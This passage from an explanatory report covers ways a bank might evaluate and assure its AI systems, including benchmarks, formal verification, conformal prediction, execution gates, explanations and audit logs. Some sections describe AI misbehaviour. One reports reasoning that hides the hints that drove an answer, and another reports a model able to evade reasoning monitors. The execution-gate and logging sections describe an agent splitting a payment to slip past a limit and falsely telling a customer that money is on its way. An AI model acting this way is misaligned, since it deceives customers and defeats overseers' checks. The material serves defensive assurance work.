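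The two results differ partly because *APTBench* correlated whole benchmarks, while Song and colleagues selected questions using known agent scores. A narrow range of models could also have weakened the correlations in *APTBench*.

The selected questions do not necessarily measure the skills an agent needs. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair software from written descriptions, but 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict scores on it tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that such questions separated the leading models best. The questions may predict programming scores only because the developers of the best programming models also happened to build the best image models. Training a model on visual puzzles would raise its predicted score even if the model became no better at repairing software.

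Song and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may fail for a model unlike those they used for calibration. They also ran every agent with the same scaffold. The bank could use such a method to decide which models to try in its refund agent, but the method predicts task success, not compliance with the bank's refund policy. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, which is another reason not to infer compliance from task success.

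### A language model with two labels

The comparison is much more direct if the bank uses a language model as a fraud classifier, as described earlier, because both classifiers are then tested on the same distribution with the same scoring rule. Comparing their precision, recall and calibration would settle whether the language model is better at that job, which no MMLU score could do. However, El Filali and Bedar warn that scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers can overestimate a model that happens to suit the format.

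Familiar mistakes carry over along with the metrics. R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the label "unsafe". A model that gives every run this label has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $\pi$ of runs that are unsafe, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe runs, $\pi$, is 52.7%, so labelling every run unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five do distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. Accuracy has a similar fault, since the fraud classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

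### Measuring the link

A score from one setting becomes useful in another once the bank has measured how the two are related. Suppose it takes 300 past disputes, asks the language model in chat how to settle each one, and then runs the refund agent on the same disputes in a copy of the payment system. The model gives the right answer in chat for 95% of them. The agent settles 2% of those disputes wrongly, and 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

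$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%.$$

If an updated model gets 97% right in chat, the same calculation predicts an error rate of 3.1%. This assumes that the update hasn't changed the 2% or the 40%, which it may have. The 40% is also imprecise, because it comes from 6 errors in 15 disputes and the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. The bank can use the prediction to decide whether the update is worth a full trial, but it still needs that trial before deploying the new version.

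Without such a measurement, the bank can draw only limited conclusions:

| Evidence | Reasonable inference | Still to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on broad capability tests | The model is probably too weak to shortlist | Performance of the models that remain |
| Frequent refusals in chat | The model recognises some forbidden requests | Forbidden calls with the bank's tools and permissions |
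| A successful attack on the assistant | An agent on the same model may have the same weakness | What the attack can do through the agent's tools |
| Low error rate of the fraud classifier | Its score is a sound input on similar payments | Whether the agent uses the score correctly |

A failure is more likely than a success to carry over from one system to another. If an attack makes the assistant reveal another customer's balance, the bank has good reason to try it on an agent that uses the same model. If the assistant resists the attack, the agent may still fail, because it reads receipts and calls tools that the assistant does not have.

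Evidence about parts outside the model can carry over completely when the model changes. An execution gate that blocks every payment above $300 without an employee's approval does so whichever language model proposes the payment. The bank can replace the model without retesting that limit if the gate's code is unchanged and every payment still has to pass through it.

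## Mathematical guarantees

Few guarantees in machine learning are as simple as the limit that an execution gate enforces. A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those that no test or search has tried. But it always establishes a specific property under specific assumptions, so the bank has to check whether the assumptions are true of its own system and whether the property is one it needs.

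### Proving a property of a whole network

Certified robustness means proving that no permitted change to an input alters the model's predicted label. Software called a verifier can often do this exactly for a small neural network.

Many networks consist mostly of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, and verifiers make use of this. Take a network with two units,

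$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2,$$

and suppose we want to prove that $f(x)$ never exceeds 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most 2. That bound is too loose. The verifier therefore splits the problem at $x = 1$, where the second unit switches on. Below 1 the second term is zero and $f(x) = x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, $f(x) = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The claim holds in both cases, so it holds for infinitely many inputs.

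If $m$ units could each be on or off, there may be $2^m$ cases. Verifiers use quick bounds to settle most of them and split the problem into smaller cases only where the bounds are too loose. If a property is false, they try to find an input that violates it.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this method now reaches. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Its results on five sets of problems were:

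| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is clearly a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a few pixels, while the transformer problems allow a change to every colour value. Their designers had also removed images that were easy to prove or easy to attack. Transformers are harder to bound as well, because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a simple ReLU network. Language models are transformers too, and one with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times the size of the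 largest transformer in the table. (Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the organisers marked ten of ACT's results on other problems as wrong, so 123 is the safer figure.)

Making a classifier easier to verify also tends to lower its accuracy. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition was specially trained for easier verification. α,β-CROWN proved that this classifier labels 35.49% of test images correctly under any change of up to 8/255, and ran out of time on another 1.34%. The classifier's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, but it labels only 57.19% of unchanged images correctly. The best RobustBench model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same limit, but without a proof.

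Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers produced it in two months, mostly with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding is a harder problem to solve. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may differ between the proof and the running system.

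If the bank's fraud classifier is a small neural network, verification is probably feasible. The most useful property to verify might be that more fraud reports against a merchant never lower the score of a payment to that merchant. The competition includes similar requirements for networks that estimate the size of database results. A proof of this property would cover every payment in the stated range, but it would not show that the scores are accurate.

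In the competition's sentence problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes the list as input. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around the lists for certain rewordings. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Even a successful proof does not cover the language model, or a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

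### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the size limit by building a new classifier around the old one. It adds random noise to the input many times, has the original classifier label each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the most common label should stay the same if it led by a wide margin.

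Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large the change can be. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

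where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

The proof considers the worst possible original classifier. Among all two-class classifiers that give label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, the one most sensitive to a given change has a straight boundary at right angles to that change. After a change of length $d$, it still gives label A with probability

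$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well. The argument assumes nothing about the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

In practice the tester has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the 95% lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.88, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 1.37. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty, and each certificate takes 1,000 runs of the classifier.

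Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled under any change of length up to 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. With a noisier version, 12% of images were certified for changes up to 3.0, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. A change of length 1.0 is small. For example, it could alter 1,000 pixels by eight steps each on the 255-step scale.

The shape of the certified region is a problem for the bank. Suppose the classifier measures amounts in units of $100. A radius of 0.64 then covers a change of up to $64 in the amount if everything else stays the same. Adding noise to the amount makes sense, but adding 0.3 to a merchant category has no obvious meaning. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes variants that allow larger changes in some directions than in others.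 These would help if a thief can vary the amount more easily than the time of day, but not if the thief changes the merchant category by going to a different kind of shop.

### Prediction sets with a known error rate

Conformal prediction gives up on covering every input and instead controls how often the system is wrong. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the right one is in the set at a rate the bank chooses. The method works with any classifier:

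1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did on it, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate the bank will accept.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

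With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new payment contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A clear case gets one label, while a doubtful one gets both, in which case the bank could ask an employee.

The proof needs only a line or two. Put the new case's score for its right label together with the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. (Ties can only raise this.) In general,

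$$P(\text{right label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The model can be badly calibrated or simply bad, and the guarantee still holds. A bad model just produces larger sets.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case from the $n$ calibration cases is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the $n + 1$ cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. Fraud data often do not, because thieves change their methods and the bank needs several weeks to learn which calibration payments were fraudulent.

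The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. Once the bank has drawn its 99 cases, the true coverage is fixed but unknown, and it typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 cases the typical difference is 0.3 points.

It is an average over payments as well, which matters more. If coverage is 95% on the nine-tenths of payments that are domestic and 45% on foreign ones, the total is still 90%:

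$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%.$$

The problem is worse for rare labels. A system that always returned the set {honest} would reach 99.9% coverage while missing every fraud. The bank can fix this by calibrating each label separately. With 99 known frauds, it can set a threshold so that the set for a fraudulent payment includes "fraud" at least 90% of the time. The bank can also calibrate each customer group separately, but a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per group. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the method has to return every label. The bank cannot get the same guarantee for an individual payment, because it has no calibration sample of payments exactly like that one.

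### Withholding claims from an answer

There are too many acceptable answers for the assistant to return them all, so the software can split an answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score and withhold those with low scores. The score might be the share of ten new answers to the same question that agree with the claim.

To choose the cut-off, the bank takes 99 customer questions, lets the assistant answer them and has staff mark every claim as true or false. For each answer, the bank records the highest confidence that the assistant gave to a false claim, or zero if there was none. It uses the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as the cut-off, and the assistant then states only claims with a confidence above it. A new answer contains a false claim only if the highest confidence that the assistant gave to a false claim exceeds the cut-off. By the same argument as before, that happens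 for at most 10% of questions.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and a customer asks about using a card abroad. The assistant drafts three claims: that the fee is 3% (confidence 0.95), that it applies to cash withdrawals too (0.80) and that premium customers are exempt (0.40). The software withholds the third. If the exemption is real, a premium customer gets an answer in which every statement is true but the exemption that applies to them is missing.

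An empty answer always counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful. How much of an answer the assistant keeps depends on whether the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. Suppose the model learned last year's fees and repeats them with full confidence in 15 of the 99 calibration answers. The cut-off then rises to the maximum, and the assistant meets the 90% target by withholding every claim. The bank would do better to correct the help pages and calibrate again.

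The guarantee still requires exchangeability, so the calibration questions should be a random sample of real customer questions. A new savings product could break the guarantee within a day, because customers would start asking about terms that appear in none of the 99 calibration questions.

### When actions change the data

An agent's choices affect what it sees next. If it asks a customer for a receipt, the next message will probably contain one. If the bank calibrates a threshold on recorded steps and then uses it to steer the agent, later steps will come from conversations that the unsteered agent would never have had, so they will no longer be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

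A 90% guarantee per step would be of little use over 50 steps. Keeping the chance of any error to 10% or less, without assuming that errors are independent across steps, would require an error rate of at most 0.2% per step. That takes at least 499 calibration cases for each step, all drawn from the situations that the new agent will create.

Treating a whole dispute as one case works better. The bank runs the finished agent on 99 staged disputes and records its confidence in each final decision. It then applies the method for claims, with the decision as the only claim, to set a cut-off. If the agent's confidence in a real dispute is at or below the cut-off, an employee takes over before any money moves. Because the cut-off applies only at the end, it does not change the agent's earlier steps. At most 10% of disputes will end in a wrong decision by the agent, as long as real disputes resemble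 the staged ones.

The guarantee allows wrong decisions on up to 10% of all disputes. If the agent is confident enough to decide only 20% of them, half of its decisions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the mix of disputes stays the same over time, and customers may submit more small claims if they learn that the agent pays them without much proof.

An adaptive version drops exchangeability altogether. The bank keeps a running allowance $\alpha_t$, starting at 0.1, and updates it after each dispute:

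$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.01\,(0.1 - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the agent made a wrong decision and 0 otherwise. Each wrong decision lowers the allowance by 0.009, and every other dispute raises it by 0.001. A lower allowance means a stricter cut-off, and at zero or below the agent passes every dispute to an employee. The allowance can therefore never fall below −0.01. Adding up the updates over $T$ disputes gives

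$$\text{share of wrong decisions} \le 10\% + \frac{0.11}{0.01\,T}.$$

After 1,000 disputes, the share is at most 11.1%, even if customers do their best to fool the agent. The guarantee holds because the agent has to stop when it makes too many mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how good the agent is. It also requires the bank to learn the outcome of each dispute before the next one. Fraud reports arrive weeks later, so many wrong refunds could go out before the cut-off tightened. The guarantee also limits only how many mistakes the agent makes, not how serious they are, and one leaked file of customer records might cost more than thousands of mistaken refunds.

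### Execution gates

For rare and expensive actions, a flat prohibition is more useful than an error rate. The bank places a gate between the agent and the payment system. The agent proposes an action $a$, the gate applies a rule $g$ to the action and the recorded state $s$, and the action takes effect only if $g(s,a) = 0$, meaning that the rule has no objection. For every action in every run, then,

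$$\text{executed}(a) \Rightarrow g(s,a) = 0.$$

The proof does not rely on any assumptions about the language model. An attacker who gains complete control of the agent through a planted instruction can make it propose a $10,000 payment, but the gate will still refuse the payment unless an employee's approval is on record.

Huang attaches two conditions. Every relevant action must pass through the gate, and the state the gate checks must be the state in which the action takes effect. The bank could break the first condition by giving the agent another tool that issues vouchers, or permission to run code that can reach the payment system directly. It could break the second if two payments arrive together. Suppose the daily limit is $300 and the agent proposes two $200 refunds at once. The gate may look up the day's total for both before either goes through, find zero each time and release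 $400. The usual remedy is to lock the account record until the first payment is complete.

The record may also be wrong. In Huang's telecom example, a gate can stop a line from being restored after its contract ends only if the record shows that the contract has ended. The stronger guarantee, that the system never restores a line whose contract has in fact ended, remains unproved because nothing in the system reads the contract's true state. Huang shows that, in general, if two situations look identical to a checker and only one is allowed, the checker must get one of them wrong. At the bank, a hotel refund that has not yet reached the records looks the same as one the hotel never made.

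A gate also cannot make the agent act. Huang's example is a rule that the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair. Refusing tool calls will not produce a diagnostic. Similarly, a gate that refused every payment would enforce all the bank's prohibitions, but no customer would get a refund. The bank can turn some duties into prohibitions, such as "no payment before the agent has checked both records", but it cannot do this with the duty to pay a refund that is due. It could add a timer that hands any open dispute to an employee after five days, but payment would then depend on the employee.

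The rule also needs careful wording. If the limit is $300 per payment, an agent that cannot pay $420 at once could pay $210 twice. The gate would work exactly as specified, and the customer would still get $420 without approval. The rule should limit the total for each dispute.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach of placing simple guards around learned components works well here because the gate only has to read an amount and an approval. They point out that many guards need assurance of their own. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, usually with machine learning. A gate that had to decide whether a receipt is genuine would also need its own assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards that end in conventional software, and they consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

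### Machine-checked certificates

Gates and filters are software, so they can have bugs. A proof assistant such as Lean can remove some of the doubt about whether they work correctly. A programmer states what a piece of code should do and supplies a formal proof that it does, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this to the calculations around a language model, but not to the model itself. For example, Lean can check that a stated formula, applied to given inputs, yields a score of 82.3%. Proving in Lean that a legal brief is sound would require a formal description of the law and the facts. Each certificate comes with a list of its unproved assumptions.

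One certificate concerns contradictions between an answer and the retrieved documents. Models split the answer into claims and score how far the documents support or contradict each one. The software blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. This catches errors that a simple support score would miss, such as a medical recommendation that is 95% well supported but includes a claim that contradicts the drug's label. The proof covers the blocking rule and assumes that the models split and scored the claims correctly.

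In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the check caught every contradiction that Koomullil planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A rival method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of those answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several earlier versions of this test, so results on a new dataset would be more convincing.

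Another certificate checks an agent's proposed actions against conditions that must hold before and after each one. In a simulated file system, it blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's 95% target, and no legitimate deletions or similar changes. A list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The certificate missed the other third because the written conditions did not cover them. This does not invalidate the proofs, which show only that the software enforces those conditions. Developers can use a log of the missed actions to identify conditions to add, but later attacks may exploit other gaps.

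The bank could use such a certificate to check the arithmetic of a refund. Lean could check that the payment equals the disputed charge minus everything the merchant has already returned, according to the records. That would rule out a coding error in the calculation, but the agent would still have to judge whether the customer deserves the refund.

### What each proof leaves open

| System and method | Specified | Assumed | Unproved |
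|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier: network verification | More fraud reports never lower the score | The verifier is correct and rounding makes no difference | Whether the scores are accurate |
| Fraud classifier: randomized smoothing | Same label for all changes within the radius | The noisy samples are random and numerous enough | Whether the label is right; larger changes |
| Fraud classifier: conformal prediction | Right label in the set for 90% of payments | New payments are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Coverage for a group without its own calibration |
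| Assistant: withholding claims | No false claim in 90% of answers | Questions are exchangeable and staff marked the claims correctly | Whether the answer is complete or useful |
| Assistant: checked certificate | The software applies the blocking rule correctly | The model split and scored the claims correctly | Whether the answer is true |
| Refund agent: execution gate | No total above $300 without a recorded approval | Every payment passes through the gate and the record is current | Whether refunds are due, and whether the agent pays those that are |

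The specifications in the later rows are less directly about the model. For the classifier, they describe the learned function or its errors. For the agent, the only exact guarantee covers the software around it, and the quality of its decisions has to be tested in trials.

The bank can combine guarantees about the same deployment by adding up the failure rates they allow. If it has shown that the agent skips a required check in at most 2% of disputes and discloses personal data in at most 1%, then at most 3% of disputes involve one or both failures, whether or not the two are related. A prohibition that a gate enforces adds nothing to the total. But Huang warns against adding results from different deployments. If the bank measured the 2% and the 1% before it installed the gate, it has to run those trials again with the gate in place, because an agent whose payment the gate has refused may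 try another tool or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

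## Explanations, reasoning traces and action logs

When the bank blocks a payment, the customer may ask why. Test scores and proofs concern many payments, so they don't explain why the bank blocked this one. The bank can give her several kinds of explanation, but any of them can be convincing and false. Before using one as evidence, the bank needs to know whether it reflects what produced the output.

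### Models that people can read

A decision is easiest to explain when the model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. Suppose a bank's points card gives a payment three points for a foreign merchant, two for an amount above $500 and one for being made at night, and the bank blocks any payment with five points or more. An employee can tell a customer that her payment was blocked because it was foreign and above $500, and that nothing else affected the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines interpretability similarly, as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

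A card with 400 rules would lose most of this advantage. A short card may also catch less fraud than a neural network, but the bank can measure the difference by testing both on the same held-out payments. A readable rule can still be a bad one. The shortcut described earlier, in which a classifier treats one ticket-selling site as suspicious, would appear on the card as a line giving that site extra points, but someone would still have to realise that the line reflects a coincidence.

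### Dividing up the score of one alert

If the bank keeps its complex classifier, it can use feature attribution, which divides a single prediction among the inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.82 to a $900 payment abroad. The bank compares this with a reference payment of $40 at home, which scores 0.02. To divide the difference of 0.80 between amount and country, it also scores the two mixed cases:

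| | Home | Abroad |
|---|---:|---:|
| $40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| $900 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It changes the features from the reference to the actual payment one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each:

$$\phi_{\text{amount}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.12-0.02)+(0.82-0.22)\big] = 0.35,$$

$$\phi_{\text{country}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.22-0.02)+(0.82-0.12)\big] = 0.45.$$

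The two values add up to 0.80, as they must. With 30 features there would be about a billion combinations to score, so software usually doesn't score them all.

These numbers are easy to misread. Suppose the bank blocks payments that score above 0.30, and the customer asks whether the same purchase would have gone through at home. The bank should answer by running the classifier again with the country changed. The table shows that the score would have been 0.12, so the payment would have gone through. Someone who instead subtracted the country's 0.45 from 0.82 would get 0.37 and wrongly conclude that the payment would still have been blocked. This happens because the attribution splits the joint effect of amount and country between them, whereas all of that effect disappears when the payment is at home.

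The result also depends on the reference. If this customer usually spends $40 abroad, the bank might use that as the reference instead. The difference to explain is then 0.60, and all of it comes from the amount. Neither attribution is wrong, since each uses a different reference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and want anyone who reports an attribution to state them.

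Another assumption is how to fill in the features that the method treats as absent. It can take their values from reference payments or from payments that resemble the one being explained, and the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Using reference payments can create payments that would never occur. Using similar payments can give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores but that correlates with one it uses, so a bank checking whether its classifier relies on customers' postcodes could get a false alarm.

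Different explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The bank should therefore choose its method and reference before it looks at any results. Otherwise, an employee who wants to defend a decision can try several methods and keep the most convenient explanation.

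### Does the attribution depend on the model?

An attribution method should at least give different results when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the highlighted images before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its highlighted images with those from one trained on the correct labels.

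The plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its images did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Some of these images resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a trained model.

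The problem was hard to spot by looking at the images. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the old and new attribution values, with their signs included, had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

Later work has made failing these tests look less serious. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. There, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained model, and its images differed visibly from those for a random model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues showing that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. However, new methods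 can still fail badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the images that one method, SplitLRP, produced before and after the last three layers of a network were randomised.

The bank can run the second test on its own classifier by training a copy on shuffled fraud labels and applying the attribution method to both models for the same alerts. If the attributions barely differ, they are probably useless for finding faults in the classifier. If they differ a lot, the method has met only a minimum requirement, because an attribution can depend on the model and still be misleading.

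### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The bank's assistant might write that the customer is asking about a cash withdrawal abroad, that the help page gives a fee of 3%, and that the answer is therefore 3%. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

It can be unfaithful because the model generates its answer from the whole of the preceding text:

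$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{reasoning}).$$

Something in the prompt can therefore change the answer directly, without appearing in the reasoning. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that plausible explanations may come to replace evidence, because models write just as fluently when they have no sound basis for their claims.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

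Both models date from early 2025, and following a hint takes little reasoning. A model is less able to omit a step from its written reasoning when it needs that step to reach the answer. But the experiment shows that the bank can't rule out the influence of a customer's name or dialect just because the assistant's reasoning never mentions it. Changing the name and asking again is a better test.

Written reasoning can be useful even when incomplete, because it sometimes exposes misbehaviour that the final answer hides. Developers therefore use other models to monitor it. This has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI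 researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI adds that Astra could evade its monitors, though most of this evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

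A model that commits fewer violations can still have more undetected ones if monitoring is weaker. If a model commits violations at rate $v$ and the monitor catches a share $m$, the rate of undetected violations is $v(1-m)$. With invented numbers, a model that violates a rule in 1% of runs and is caught 90% of the time has an undetected rate of 0.1%. A model that violates it in 0.5% of runs but is caught only 60% of the time has an undetected rate of 0.2%. The bank would need both $v$ and $m$ for its own agent to tell which model is safer.

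### Pointing to the evidence

The assistant can also justify an answer by citing the help page that supports it. An employee can check the citation without knowing how the model works, but a right answer may still come from old training data instead of the page.

People may not use such evidence even when they have it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 researchers two tasks that involved editing text written by a language model. One interface offered ordinary source citations, while the other matched each claim with its evidence and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The detailed interface significantly lowered participants' trust in the model, but judging by how much they edited, they relied on its text as much as they did with ordinary citations. The study was small and participants had limited time, but bank employees who review answers all day are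 also short of time. The bank should therefore measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch, not just ask whether they find the explanations helpful.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. In principle this could reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which tries to express the model's activity $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

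$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction in the model's internal space. Researchers label each direction, which might correspond to legal terms, for example, by looking at the texts that activate it. Such features are more useful than labels alone because researchers can suppress or strengthen them and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's features for suspicious content.

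It is hard to know whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

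A further experiment, on real language models, compared trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts were fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. In many settings, autoencoders trained on the random models got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. But the features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained models.

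These results show that a feature with a clear label and a good score may reveal little about what the model learned, though they don't show that all such features are meaningless. Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The bank couldn't inspect its model's internal activity anyway, because it reaches the model only through a vendor's interface. For now, a claim about internal features might give the bank a reason to run a particular test, but it is weak grounds for approving the assistant.

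### What an agent's log must record

Suppose the refund agent has paid the $420 hotel refund described earlier, and an auditor wants to know how this happened. For an action, the auditor needs more than the reason for the final decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, lists eight things that a record should establish. For the hotel refund they might be:

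| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, and any other agent that passed it the task |
| On whose authority? | The employee's approval, and what it covered |
| What was done? | The payment proposed, the gate's decision and the result |
| Under which policy? | The refund rules in force at the time |
| On what basis? | The records, messages and memory notes the agent read |
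| What did it touch? | The accounts and tools it used |
| Which versions? | Model, prompt and list of tools |
| How reliable is the record? | Signatures or other protection against changes |

The log has to store each tool call and what the tool returned. In the hotel case, the payment lookup returned the previous day's record, which did not yet show the hotel's refund. If the log contains only the call, an auditor who repeats it a week later will see the refund and may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it.

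*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each check of a rule against a log three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not allow an answer. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot use it to check the rule that payments above $300 need approval, however many other events it contains. An empty approval field can also be ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody approved the payment or that nobody recorded the approval. The software should therefore record explicitly when an approval step starts and how it ends.

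The log also has to include failed attempts. Two successful payments of $210 may look like ordinary refunds on their own, but if the log also shows that the gate had just refused a payment of $420, the auditor can see that the agent probably split the payment to get around the limit.

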